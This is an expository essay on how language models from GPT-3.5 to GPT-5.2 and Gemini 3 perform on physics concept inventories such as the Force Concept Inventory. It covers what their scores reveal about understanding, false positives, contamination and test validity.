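# Language Models and Conceptual Physics Tests: What Success Shows About Understanding

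## The question and the first tests of language models

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text, and often images, how to continue or answer what a user gives it. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It first ran on a language model called GPT-3.5, and in March 2023 OpenAI added a stronger one, GPT-4. Any ability either model has to answer questions about a falling ball or a collision comes from text in which people discuss such things, not from laws of physics that someone programmed into it.

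Physics teachers soon wondered how well language models would do in their subject. Since the early 1990s they have given students concept inventories, which are standardised multiple-choice tests of the ideas in a subject, with little or no calculation. These tests are meant to identify students who can put numbers into a memorised formula without understanding what the formula is about. Language models now answer most introductory questions of this kind correctly. That would be good evidence of understanding in a student, but it is much less clear what it shows about a program, partly because understanding physics involves a good deal that a single multiple-choice test leaves out, such as drawing the right diagram or recognising where an analogy fails.

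The first studies date from early 2023, and models have improved greatly since. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading models now get almost every clearly stated, textbook-style physics problem right. The early studies are still worth reading closely because one of the researchers was unusually careful about what he was and wasn't asking.

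### The Force Concept Inventory

Both researchers in this early work used the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), the best-known concept inventory in physics. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer published it in *Force Concept Inventory* (1992) after a decade of research on what students believe about motion before they are taught about it. The original had 29 questions, and the version in use since 1995 has 30, on motion, gravity and Newton's laws. The test requires no mathematics. Students need about half an hour for it, according to PhysPort, a website that supplies physics instructors with tests. *The Benefits and Challenges of a Quantum Computing Concept Inventory* (2025) recounts how the FCI's success led physicists to write many inventories for other topics.

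Each question has one right answer and four distractors, which are wrong options written to attract people with a particular mistaken idea. *Evaluating Concept Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, calls the distractors "malicious". In one question, a large truck hits a small car head-on, and the student must pick which vehicle exerts the greater force on the other. By Newton's third law, the two forces are equal. When 415 students at one American university took the test before their physics course, about three quarters chose the truck.

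That choice reflects a misconception, a mistaken idea common among learners, and Hestenes and colleagues listed 28 of them in a table. Many involve what they call impetus, a supposed power inside a moving object that keeps it going and is gradually used up. In Newton's physics, an object needs nothing to keep it moving, only a force to change how it moves. Professors tended to find the questions trivial until their own students took the test. In the 1992 data, 612 pupils in regular Arizona high-school physics averaged 27% before the course and 48% after it. A regular introductory class at Harvard averaged 77% at the end.

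Two thresholds from that paper reappear in the work on language models. Hestenes and colleagues thought that students who score below about 60% have too weak a grasp of Newtonian ideas to solve problems effectively, and they were willing to call students who score about 80% or more Newtonian thinkers. They also warned against relying on any single question, since people without the concept sometimes choose the right answer. Researchers still argue about whether even the total score measures what it was intended to measure.

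### A ball cut loose from a circle

One question shows how the test works and how language models did on it. Someone swings a steel ball on a rope in a horizontal circle, and the rope breaks near the ball. Seen from above, which path does the ball then follow?

The ball goes straight on in the direction it was moving when the rope broke. Until then, the rope's pull kept bending its path into a circle. Without that pull, no sideways force acts on the ball, so by Newton's first law its horizontal motion continues in a straight line. Gravity still pulls the ball down, but doesn't turn it left or right. Some students expect the ball to keep curving, a belief that Hestenes and colleagues list as "circular impetus".

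In the printed version, the student chooses among paths in a drawing. ChatGPT could take only text in early 2023, so somebody had to describe the drawing in words. In *AI and the FCI*, the University of Colorado physicist Colin West (2023) used compass directions. He avoided the obvious description of the right path, "tangential to the circle", because "tangential" appears so often near "circular motion" that a student or a program could pick it by association, without understanding anything. In his version, the ball is moving north when the rope breaks, and the options are that it starts north and soon curves west, goes straight north, goes straight northeast, starts east and soon curves north, or goes straight east.

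GPT-3.5 chose the first of these, north and then curving west. Its explanation, which West printed in his follow-up paper, begins with the correct principle that the ball will continue in a straight line tangential to the circle. GPT-3.5 then inferred from the ball's northward motion that its tangential velocity points east, and added that gravity pulls the ball down towards the Earth, which supposedly bends its path to the west. GPT-4 correctly answered, in two sentences, that inertia keeps the ball moving in the direction it had when the string broke, so it goes north in a straight line. It gave the same answer when West asked again.

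West (2023), in *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, guesses at the reason for the difference. In writing about physics, "tangential" is associated with release from a circle, but there is no reason for "north" to be. GPT-3.5 could therefore produce the general principle and then fail to connect it with the facts of this case. He supposes that GPT-4 had learned a deeper pattern, in which solutions take their direction from the wording of the problem. This explanation fits the two answers, but it is speculation, because he could only observe the systems from outside.

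The answer letter alone would have been misleading in this case. A ball that kept going anticlockwise round the circle would also run north and then bend west, so a teacher marking the sheet would suspect circular impetus, the belief that a ball made to move in a circle will keep curving on its own. But GPT-3.5 attributed the westward bend to gravity, which a student with that belief would not do.

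### The scores from early 2023

Gerd Kortemeyer of ETH Zurich ran the first such test. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, the assessments of a whole introductory physics course, including homework, quizzes, programming exercises and a final exam, and concluded that it would narrowly pass. The assessments included all 30 questions of the FCI, with the figures turned into text as one would for a blind student (Kortemeyer, 2023, *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*). ChatGPT got 18 right, or 60%, which is exactly the threshold from 1992.

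He found this result surprisingly good and immediately suspected that the test had been in the model's training data. To check, he rewrote the last question with a different scenario and reordered the options. ChatGPT still answered it correctly. This is somewhat reassuring, but he checked only one of the thirty questions this way.

West's first paper appeared a month later. He dropped seven questions because he thought they relied too heavily on their figures to be described fairly in words. GPT-3.5 answered 15 of the remaining 23 correctly. When GPT-4 came out later, West tested it too. *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* (2023) reports that GPT-4 answered 22 of the 23 correctly and calls this expert-level performance. In his second paper, from April 2023, West restored the seven questions so that others could compare results. GPT-3.5 scored 15 out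 of 30, and GPT-4 scored 28.

| Study | Questions | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kortemeyer | 30 | 18 | not tested |
| West, first paper | 23 | 15 | not tested |
| West, second paper | 30 | 15 | 28 |

The seven restored questions added nothing to GPT-3.5's total and six points to GPT-4's. The gap between Kortemeyer's 18 and West's 15 probably means very little. The two men described the figures differently, OpenAI updated the model between their tests, and GPT-3.5's answers varied considerably from one attempt to the next.

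West compared the models with those same 415 students, whose median score at the end of their course in 2018 was 56%. Whether GPT-3.5 beat that median in the first study depends on how one counts the seven questions it wasn't given. It scored 65% (15 of 23) if they are left out and 50% (15 of 30) if they are counted as wrong. West saw a case for counting them as wrong, because part of understanding a physics problem is being able to combine information from words and pictures, and GPT-3.5 couldn't use pictures. On the full test in the second paper, GPT-3.5 scored at the 39th percentile of the class and GPT-4 above the 96th.

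He also worked out, half in jest, what the upgrade would amount to if GPT-3.5 were a student before a course and GPT-4 the same student afterwards. Physics educators measure the effect of a course by the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a class actually achieves:

$$g = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{100 - \text{score before}} = \frac{93.3 - 50}{100 - 50} \approx 0.87$$

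According to PhysPort, courses built around active student participation average 0.39 and traditional lectures average 0.22. West himself called the comparison "somewhat inapt", because replacing a model isn't the same as teaching it.

### What the explanations revealed

A multiple-choice score doesn't show the reasoning behind an answer, so West asked for a short explanation with each answer and graded the explanations too. He judged each explanation by whether an expert physicist could plausibly have written its content, however stilted the prose. Any statement that a trained physicist would not reasonably have made counted against the explanation, even if the answer didn't depend on it. West was the only grader and knew that a machine had written the answers, although he thought most cases were clear-cut.

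Ten of GPT-3.5's 23 explanations in the first study passed. One of them answered a question about which forces act on a ball during its flight after a boy throws it straight up. GPT-3.5 chose gravity alone and added that no upward force acts once the ball has left the hand. After a semester of physics, 38% of West's students had chosen an option that included an upward force.

Another five explanations supported the right answer but added a false statement that the question didn't require. In one question, a rocket drifts sideways through space and then fires its engine at right angles to its motion. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the rocket's speed increases, but its explanation added that the rocket moves in a circle. A force produces circular motion only if its direction keeps changing to stay perpendicular to the velocity, and the rocket's thrust points the same way throughout. West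 guessed that GPT-3.5 associated perpendicular forces with circular motion because texts on circular motion mention them so often.

The last eight were hopeless. In the first question of the test, two balls of different weight drop from a roof. GPT-3.5 stated both that they land at the same time and that the heavier one falls faster, then chose the heavier one. West wondered whether the problem was ambiguous because it doesn't rule out air resistance, so he added a phrase that did. GPT-3.5 now explained that both balls fall at the same rate but concluded that the lighter one lands in half the time. On a later attempt with the same wording, it gave a clear and entirely correct answer.

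Half of those eight questions originally had figures and now depended on compass directions. West acknowledged that the model's errors on them might come from trouble with directions and be weak evidence about its grasp of physics. That is a reasonable explanation for those questions, but it doesn't account for the model's answer about the two falling balls.

The two researchers interpreted GPT-3.5's mistakes differently. Kortemeyer thought they looked like a beginner's, because several of the chosen options had an object move off at once in the direction of a push, regardless of its earlier motion, which is a classic impetus error. West thought almost all the wrong explanations were random or contradicted themselves, whereas a student's mistake usually follows some logic from a false premise. Kortemeyer lists most of these errors by the option chosen, but an option can look like a misconception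 when the explanation behind it does not, as the ball on the rope shows. West's evidence seems better on this point.

West judged 26 of GPT-4's 30 explanations fully correct and found small, unnecessary errors in three. Only one showed the incoherence seen earlier. It was for a question about two blocks sliding side by side, in which the student sees their positions at equal time intervals and has to say whether they ever have the same speed. One block moves at a constant speed. The other starts slower, speeds up and ends faster, so their speeds must match at some moment. GPT-4 did all the arithmetic correctly but drew the wrong conclusion at the end, much as GPT-3.5 had done in Kortemeyer's study. Its other wrong answer, about a box pushed along a floor, would have been right if air resistance mattered, and its explanation was consistent with that. When West told it to ignore air resistance,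 it repeatedly answered correctly.

### Asking the same question again

A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. West used ChatGPT's button for regenerating a response to test how stable its answers were. In the first study, he pressed it three times for each question. GPT-3.5 kept switching answers only on some of the eight questions where its explanations had made no sense. Two of its correct answers also changed, but it returned to them most of the time. In the second study, with ten repetitions, about a third of GPT-3.5's answers varied significantly, while GPT-4's answers barely changed, including the two wrong ones.

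West found the pattern mildly impressive. GPT-3.5's correct answers were fairly reliable, and they generally stayed correct when he changed irrelevant details, such as having a girl toss a rock instead of a boy throwing a steel ball. But when he asked GPT-3.5, in the same paper, to rank its three best options instead of naming one, nine of the 23 answers changed, including four that had been correct. The total fell only from 15 to 14, because three wrong answers became right. Since more than a quarter of the correct answers changed with the format of the reply, they were less reliable than they had seemed.

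### Why West wrote "projects"

West's first paper is subtitled "Can ChatGPT Project an Understanding of Introductory Physics?" He deliberately used the verb "project", which a friend had suggested, to mean behaving as someone who understands would, whether or not any understanding lies behind the behaviour. A poker player can similarly project confidence whether he holds good cards or is bluffing, and the other players see no difference. West could test for projected understanding with a set of physics questions. He left the question of whether ChatGPT really understood to philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, because he didn't think a physicist was equipped to settle it.

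He nevertheless wrote in an endnote that ChatGPT "certainly does not" understand the topics it can discuss. A month later, once he had GPT-4's results, he speculated that they might support inferentialism, a philosophical view that ties having a concept to using it to give and ask for reasons.

On the question he did take up, West concluded that the answer for GPT-3.5 was "yes locally, not globally". He said "locally" because the model answered some questions just as an expert might, about as often as a student heading for a B or B-minus would. But a real B student is mediocre in a fairly even way, while GPT-3.5 would explain one problem flawlessly and then produce nonsense about the next, which involved the same few ideas. West thought each such failure spoiled the impression left by the good answers, and he wrote that he would suspect cheating if a student handed in work like that. This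 seems right to me as a judgment about people, but applying it to a program needs more argument, because we have no settled expectation of how even a program's abilities should be.

With GPT-4, most of that unevenness disappeared on the FCI, although the model still got a few informally worded questions wrong and could not imitate a novice on request. West wrote that GPT-4 can respond like an expert in the vast majority of cases, for whatever subset of conceptual understanding the FCI captures. His reservation was that true understanding has many other aspects that separate experts from novices, including engaging in metaphor and using multiple representations, and he had not tried to test these.

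Physicists regularly use metaphors that treat something abstract as if it were concrete, for instance when they speak of heat as a substance that flows from one body into another. An expert knows how far to trust such metaphors. A representation is a way to express a physical situation, such as words, a graph, a diagram or an equation, and experts move easily between these forms.

Twenty of the 30 questions on the FCI refer to a figure that a student has to read. West put all of these figures into words before giving the questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the models did not even have to do the visual interpretation that the FCI normally requires.

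## What a correct answer shows about a student and about a model

GPT-4's score of 28 out of 30 is the number of multiple-choice questions it answered correctly. Inferring understanding from such a score requires an argument, and physicists developed theirs for students, based on what they had learned about students. The argument is decent but has some weaknesses, and a few of its steps rely on facts about people that may not hold for a language model.

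### From interviews to thresholds

About half of the FCI's questions come from an older test by Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes of Arizona State University. In early versions of that test, students wrote answers in their own words. *The initial knowledge state of college physics students* (Halloun and Hestenes, 1985) reports that more than 1,000 students took some version of the test over three years. Halloun and Hestenes then used the answers that reflected the most common misconceptions as the wrong options in a multiple-choice test. These options attract students because other students had already come up with them unprompted.

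Next they checked that the choices were meaningful. Eleven graduate students agreed on the right answer to every question. In interviews, beginners almost always repeated their written answers, could usually give reasons for them, and didn't abandon them easily when the interviewer discussed the question. Scores from before the course correlated at about 0.56 with students' total exam marks, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

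For the FCI, Hestenes and two colleagues divided the Newtonian idea of force into six parts: the description of motion, each of Newton's three laws, the rule for combining forces, and the different kinds of force. One of the colleagues, Gregg Swackhamer, interviewed 20 students about their choices. Students who had the relevant concept rarely picked a wrong option, but students who lacked it picked the right one fairly often, for non-Newtonian reasons. The three therefore advised teachers to treat a score as an upper bound on a student's understanding, except perhaps when it is above 80%.

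A right answer given without the understanding a question is meant to detect is a false positive, and a wrong answer given despite that understanding is a false negative. In *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, Hestenes and Halloun (1995) put the chance of a false negative below 10%. False positives are harder to prevent, since a blind guess among five options has a one-in-five chance of being right. To limit them, Hestenes and Halloun relied on attractive wrong options to draw guessers away from the right one, and on several questions about each idea, so that a wrong answer to one could offset a lucky answer to another.

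They also raised the upper threshold from 80% to 85%, above which they were confident that a student was a Newtonian thinker. They kept the lower threshold at 60%, the point where students have "barely begun" to reason coherently with Newtonian concepts. Part of the evidence for the lower threshold came from an honours course for students with exceptional records, where everyone who started below 60% had difficulty and those who started above it did not. That evidence is useful to a teacher deciding whom to help, but neither threshold is a natural boundary, and both depend on the judgment of people who had interviewed a great many students.

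### The dispute over what the questions have in common

In 1995 Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller analysed students' answers to the test using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of questions that the same people tend to get right or wrong together. If four questions all test Newton's third law, students who grasp the law should mostly get all four right, and students who don't should mostly miss them. Huffman and Heller found that the questions did not group along the six parts of the force concept. They concluded that the questions are only loosely related and that teachers should hesitate to say that the test measures students' understanding of a "force concept".

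Hestenes and Halloun answered that the six parts describe Newton's concept, not how students think. Most students in such a sample don't yet think in Newtonian terms, and their beliefs are only loosely connected, so their answers shouldn't be expected to fall into Newtonian groups. A fair test, they wrote, would need people who certainly understand the concept, such as physics professors. They guaranteed that among professors, every question would correlate almost perfectly with every other.

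Heller and Huffman then argued that although a low score shows that a student lacks the concept, a high score doesn't show that the student has a coherent one. Among 103 university students who scored over 85%, only 22 of 300 correlations between pairs of questions were above 0.19.

The next reply, from Halloun and Hestenes, in *The search for conceptual coherence in FCI data*, is about the arithmetic of that correlation. For two questions, let *a* be the number of students who get both wrong, *d* the number who get both right, and *b* and *c* the numbers who get only one or only the other right. The correlation is

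$$r = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

They tried it on imaginary classes of 500 students who know their Newton almost perfectly:

| Mistakes in a class of 500 | r |
|---|---|
| None | undefined (0/0) |
| One student misses both questions | 1 |
| One student misses one question | undefined (0/0) |
| Two students miss one question each, not the same one | −0.002 |

A single wrong answer therefore changes the result from perfect correlation to none, so the low correlations among high scorers aren't evidence against coherence. The earlier guarantee about the professors also fails, though Halloun and Hestenes don't mention this, because if no professor made a mistake, the correlation for every pair of questions would be 0/0, which is undefined. The evidence for coherence at high scores comes from interviews and other tests, such as one of problem solving.

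Later analyses have not confirmed the six groups. *A methodology for generating subquestions for the Force Concept Inventory* (Hull, Yasuda and Mae, 2024) summarises a 2012 factor analysis by Scott and colleagues, in which students' answers fitted the intended categories poorly and no group for the description of motion appeared. It also summarises a 2010 study in which Planinic and colleagues found that the test measured a single quality well enough in a sample of high-school students, although too many of its questions were of similar difficulty. Other researchers found groupings that made more sense in larger samples, but *Confirmatory factor analysis applied to the force concept inventory* (2018) pointed out that nobody had yet checked whether any of these groupings held for other students. So a teacher has reasonable grounds to trust the total score, but much weaker grounds to conclude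 from three or four questions that a student has mastered the second law but not the third.

Factor analysis can't be used to study a model that scores near the top of the scale, because the method needs many test-takers who make different mistakes. GPT-4 is a single test-taker and made only two mistakes.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

Yasuda, Mae and colleagues (2018) made the most careful measurement of how common false positives are, in *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*. They gave the test to 1,145 students at four Japanese universities at the start of introductory physics and got 1,110 usable answer sheets. They kept the usual 30 questions and added ten subquestions, each on a single idea that a student needs to answer one of four chosen questions. They counted a right answer to one of those four as a true positive only if the student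 also got all of its subquestions right.

One of the four is question 7, about the steel ball whose string breaks. Its two subquestions ask for the direction of the force on the ball just after the break and the direction of the ball's velocity, with "zero or not at all horizontal" among the possible answers. A student who understands will answer that no horizontal force acts and that the velocity points straight ahead. But in earlier interviews, some students had picked the right path because they thought a force was pushing the ball along it, which is the impetus idea that question 7 is supposed to detect.

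In question 16, a car pushes a broken-down truck at constant speed, and the student compares the force of the car on the truck with the force of the truck on the car. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, which holds for any two objects that act on each other. Many students choose "equal" because the speed is constant, but this confuses the third law with the first, which is about forces that balance on a single object. In one interview study, students gave this reason for eight of ten right answers. The same students would get the question wrong if the car and truck were speeding up, even though the two forces would still be equal.

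Among students who got 15 of the 30 questions right, 62% answered question 7 correctly but then missed at least one of its subquestions. The figure was 57% for question 6, which resembles question 7, and 55% for question 16. It was 11% for question 5, where the interviews had revealed no faulty reasoning. Together, these false positives account for almost two of such a student's 15 points. They become less common as scores rise, but even students with a perfect 30 averaged roughly half a false positive across the four questions.

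Slips on the extra questions may produce some of these cases, but they don't seem to be the main cause. If they were, question 5 should have had the highest rate of such cases, because it had four subquestions and the others had two each, but it did not. Yasuda and colleagues also mention an error in the opposite direction. A student can get the subquestions right for bad reasons, and the method counts that student as understanding.

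In *Towards quantification of the FCI's validity*, Hull, Yasuda and colleagues used data from 500 students to estimate false positives on the 26 questions without subquestions. Their result is more drastic: a student's true score can be less than half of the raw score. This estimate is much less certain than the rates measured for the four questions with subquestions, because it uses question 5 alone to represent all 26.

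Written answers expose the same problem. Rebello and Zollman (2004), in *The effect of distracters on student performance on the force concept inventory*, compared four FCI questions with open-ended versions. About as many students answered correctly in each format, but a significant share of the written answers matched none of the printed options. Savage and Rebello (2025), in *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, had 1,131 students explain their answers to three questions from a different test, on energy and momentum. In one question, a bullet bounces off a steel block and another sticks in a wooden block. One student correctly wrote that the steel block ends up faster, but gave as the reason that momentum isn't conserved when the bullet sticks. Momentum is conserved in both collisions, and the steel block gets more of it because its bullet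 reverses direction. This student would probably have received full credit on the multiple-choice version.

### Applying a law and finding it credible

Some students reason correctly from a law they don't believe. In the question about the truck that hits a small car, a student may remember Newton's third law, see that it applies, and mark the two forces as equal, while still thinking that the truck hits harder. A grader who read the student's explanation would find nothing wrong with it.

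McCaskey, Dancy and Elby (2003) looked for this gap in *Effects on assessment caused by splits between belief and understanding*. Students took the FCI in the ordinary way, then went through it again, marking both the answer they really believed and the answer they thought a scientist would give. The two answers differed on many questions, and more often for women than for men.

A student whose answers split still knows some physics. To mark the scientist's answer correctly, the student must know what Newton's laws imply in that situation, which is a large part of what an introductory course teaches. But the student has not reconciled the law with common sense. One way to reconcile them in the case of the truck and the car is to see that the forces are equal but the car has much less mass, so the same force changes its motion far more and it comes off worse. A student who has worked this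 out can keep the intuition that the car suffers more and give up only the idea that the truck pushes harder. McCaskey (2009), in *Comparing and Contrasting Different Methods for Probing Student Epistemology and Epistemological Development*, used a similar double questionnaire, this time asking for the answer that made most sense to the student personally. He found that in a course that pays attention to such reconciliation, ideas that students first found counterintuitive can come to make sense to them.

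It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a language model. One could ask it for a scientist's answer and then for a beginner's, and West tried something close to the second when he told ChatGPT to answer as a high-school student who doesn't yet understand Newton's laws. But if a model gave two different answers, this would show only that it can produce both. A student's believed answer comes from years of pushing furniture and catching balls. A model was trained on text by physicists and everyone else, and nobody has established which of the answers it can produce, if any, counts as its own view. The ordinary FCI score is closest to the scientist's column of the second pass, so even for people it is better evidence that they can apply a law than that they find it credible.

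### How much one right answer is worth

How strongly a right answer indicates understanding depends on how likely someone who understands is to give it, and how likely someone who doesn't is to give it anyway. An example with invented figures shows how much the second probability matters.

Suppose that before seeing any answer, a teacher thinks it equally likely that a student understands a concept or doesn't. Students who understand get the question right 95% of the time. Students who don't understand get it right 15% of the time, a little below the 20% of blind guessing, because the distractors lure them away. When the student answers correctly, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of understanding:

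$$P(\text{understands} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} \approx 0.86$$

Now replace the student with a model, and suppose that a model without understanding would still get the question right 80% of the time, by some other route:

$$P(\text{understands} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.80 \times 0.5} \approx 0.54$$

The same correct answer raises the probability of understanding from 50% to 86% for the student, but only to 54% for the model.

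Nobody knows the real value of the second figure for any model, and it differs from question to question. It isn't always low for students either, as question 7 shows. It is probably higher for models because they have other ways to get the right answer. A model's training data may include the question and its answer, or many discussions of trucks hitting cars in which the writer concludes that the forces are equal.

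### Contamination

Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. West gave several reasons to think that this hadn't happened with ChatGPT and the FCI. The test's distributors try to keep it off the open internet, and most of the copies he could find were behind passwords or paywalls. Many of these were scanned images, which a program that collects text can't read. The solutions he found were usually stored apart from the questions. He also searched the index of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that supplied much of the training text, and didn't find the few sites he knew might hold solutions.

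This was a sensible check for early 2023, but it covers only the sites he thought of, and OpenAI kept the exact training data secret. Hestenes and colleagues printed the whole FCI as an appendix to their 1992 article, along with a table of the correct answers, although the current version differs somewhat. Hull and colleagues describe the test's security as a growing problem because more students now take it online unsupervised. Leaked copies have had more time to enter the training data of each new generation of models, so West's argument doesn't automatically apply to later ones.

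Students can memorise answers too, as Hestenes and his colleagues knew when they wrote the FCI. They regarded the questions as probes that set off a student's reasoning, and wrote that supplying the answers short-circuits this process. But Halloun and Hestenes found that gains from memorised answers fade rapidly. They suspected that students who don't think in Newtonian terms find the distractors so compelling that these soon override the memorised letter. If so, the test is rather well protected against memorisation, because students keep returning to the common-sense wrong answer until they understand the right one.

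There is little reason to expect the same protection with a model. Its training ends before anyone gives it the test, and what it retains from training doesn't fade over the following weeks. Misconceptions do appear in the training text, which can make a distractor a likely continuation. But where that text contains the question with its answer, or hundreds of correct discussions of the same example, it makes the model more likely to give the correct answer.

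### Why thirty answers aren't thirty pieces of evidence

The weakness of a single piece of evidence wouldn't matter much if there were plenty of others. With the invented figures for the model, ten right answers in a row would raise the probability of understanding from 50% to 85%. This assumes that each answer is a separate piece of evidence, meaning that if a model lacks understanding, success on one question doesn't make success on the next more likely.

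That condition fails if one cause lies behind all ten answers. Suppose that four out of five models without understanding have absorbed the answers to the entire test, and the rest get everything wrong. On any one question, models without understanding still succeed 80% of the time, exactly as before. But all ten answers are now right with a probability of 80%, whereas a model that understands, and slips on 5% of questions, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time:

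$$\frac{0.95^{10} \times 0.5}{0.95^{10} \times 0.5 + 0.80 \times 0.5} \approx 0.43$$

So the perfect score slightly lowers the probability of understanding, because someone who understands occasionally makes a mistake and a stored answer key doesn't. The real situation is surely less extreme, but counting each right answer as independent evidence can badly overstate what the answers show.

Students' answers aren't fully independent either. A student who wrongly thinks a force pushes the ball along its new path can use that idea to answer both question 6 and question 7 correctly. Hestenes and Halloun were right that a false positive becomes less likely as the number of related right answers grows, but only if the contexts differ enough that the same mistake can't produce all of those answers. Changing the steel ball to a rock may not be enough to detect a model that has learned a pattern of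 wording. Asking the model the same question ten times, as West did, tests whether its answer is stable, but doesn't rule out memorisation, because a memorised answer is stable too.

### Validity for a new kind of test-taker

Construct validity is how well a test score measures the quality people say it measures. It depends on who takes the test and what one wants to conclude, as well as on the questions. A vocabulary quiz may fairly measure how much a child has read but be useless for an adult who has just memorised the word list.

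The evidence for the FCI all comes from students. It includes interviews in which they explained their choices, and the finding that students who score well also tend to be good at solving problems. Hestenes and Halloun needed that second finding because they admitted that Newtonian physics requires more than recognising the right option. Since these abilities go together in students, a teacher can measure one and infer something about the others. The student data don't show whether the abilities also go together in language models, which has to be tested separately. A ranking against a class, such as GPT-4's place above the 96th percentile, doesn't show this either, because it compares only the number of right answers, and a student at that level probably has other abilities that the test doesn't measure.

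People who credit models with understanding can reply that all of this applies to humans too. Teachers can't directly observe what goes on in a student's head. Students cram, pick up phrases from lectures, and choose right answers for wrong reasons, as the Japanese studies show. Academic success doesn't guarantee understanding either. When Hestenes interviewed 16 first-year physics graduate students about the FCI questions they had missed, only two understood every concept on the test perfectly, and three clearly did not understand Newton's third law. If we credit students with understanding despite false positives and borrowed phrases, it looks like prejudice to count these against a machine.

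The reply is a good answer to the claim that a model's right answers show nothing because the model might have reached them without understanding. A student might have done the same, and we still count the student's exam. The reply is weaker against the more modest claim that a model's right answers show less than a student's. Physicists have measured how often students answer correctly without understanding, at least on a few questions, and they know roughly what people can memorise and how soon they forget it. Much less is known about models, and the existing evidence suggests that they can more easily get right answers without understanding.

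Researchers can narrow this gap with much the same methods they use with students. They can ask a model which forces act on the ball after the string breaks, or change the car and truck question so that both vehicles speed up, and grade the model's reasons along with its answer choices. West did some of this by grading explanations, and found false positives in GPT-3.5's answers but few in GPT-4's. But a good explanation can also come from the training text, so the follow-up questions have to be ones that no model has read. Keeping a test unpublished rules out stored answers to that test, though the model may still have read hundreds of discussions of similar problems.

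## How models answer conceptual questions they have not seen

In December 2025 a group of Italian physicists gave three language models a finished concept inventory whose questions and answers had never appeared online. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which are probably the best evidence so far on how models handle conceptual physics questions they can't have memorised.

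The test is the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, 21 multiple-choice questions about how motion looks from different points of view, based on Galileo's relativity rather than Einstein's. For example, when a passenger on a smoothly moving train drops a ball, the passenger sees it fall straight down, while someone on the platform sees it follow a curve. Some questions use an accelerating viewpoint, such as that of someone in free fall, who sees things float as if there were no gravity. The physics is standard first-year material, but the scenarios, drawings and wrong answer choices were new. At the University of Trento, 267 first-year physics students had taken the test on paper after their course and averaged about 62%.

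The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which is lighter and faster than Pro. The physicists gave each model every question 30 times, each time as a screenshot in a fresh session, for a total of 1,890 responses. Both Gemini models worked in reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. GPT-5.2 did not, because OpenAI doesn't let users fix the randomness of the output while reasoning is on, and the physicists wanted the same randomness setting as in earlier studies. They later repeated the test on GPT-5.2 with reasoning on.

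| Model | Mean accuracy | Questions right in all 30 runs | Questions right in under half the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 73% | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 85% | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 86% | 11 | 2 |

All three models answered 11 of the 21 questions correctly in nearly every run, and those 11 come from different parts of the subject. A stored answer key can't explain these results. But the averages obscure some extreme results. GPT-5.2 without reasoning got one question wrong all 30 times, and Gemini 3 Pro chose the same wrong option on another question in 87% of its runs.

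### Reading the picture, doing the physics, choosing the letter

Tufino and colleagues prompted each model to describe the picture, reason step by step, and then choose a letter. This let them mark separately whether the model described the picture correctly, whether its physics was right given that description, and whether its chosen letter followed from its reasoning. They marked every response this way, including the correct ones. Two of them first marked 180 responses independently, mostly on questions they expected to be hard to judge, and disagreed about two. One person then marked the rest. The marks apply to what the model wrote, so a "visual error" is a wrong description, whatever caused it.

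Question 4 shows why the separation matters. A drone flies at right angles to the course of a boat, and the student has to compare the drone's speed as seen from the boat with its speed as seen from the shore. If the angle between the two directions of travel is *θ*, the speed seen from the boat is

$$v_{\text{seen}} = \sqrt{v_{\text{drone}}^2 + v_{\text{boat}}^2 - 2\,v_{\text{drone}}\,v_{\text{boat}}\cos\theta}$$

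At a right angle the last term is zero, so the drone looks faster from the boat whatever the two speeds are. About 84% of the students got this right. GPT-5.2 answered all 30 times that one can't tell without the numbers. It had misread the drawing as showing the drone flying partly along the boat's course. Its answer would be right for that scene, because the last term wouldn't be zero and the result would depend on the speeds. A teacher who saw only the answer sheet would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.2 can't combine velocities.

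Every wrong answer from Gemini 3 Flash was of this kind, and so were most of Gemini 3 Pro's. Reasoning mode didn't help GPT-5.2 on the drone question, where its score stayed near zero at every setting. All three models did poorly on only one question, which shows a container of water sliding down a rough slope and asks how the water's surface tilts. Flash was right in 57% of runs, Pro in 33% and GPT-5.2 in 3%, or one run. In that run, GPT-5.2 argued that the surface would be steeper than the slope, which is physically impossible, but it chose the correct drawing because it also misread the drawing.

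GPT-5.2 also made real physics errors. In question 17, a pendulum with a rigid rod is in free fall, and the student has to say how the bob moves as seen by someone falling with it. Gravity has no effect from that viewpoint, but the rod still pulls the bob towards the pivot, so the bob moves in a circle at constant speed. In 12 of its 30 runs, GPT-5.2 wrote that nothing could keep the bob in a circle and that it must move in a straight line, then chose "parabolic motion" as the closest description. With reasoning on, it got this question right every time, whereas only 31% of the students got it right.

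The share of visual errors is partly due to this test's many hand-drawn scenes in perspective. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, gave 15 university problems with diagrams to models of about the same age, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 94% and 100% in each subject. Models must also misread drawings more often than the relativity scores suggest. On a companion question about water on a frictionless slope, the two Gemini models misdescribed the drawings in 23 and 25 of their 30 runs but still answered correctly every time, because they had misread only one of the wrong options.

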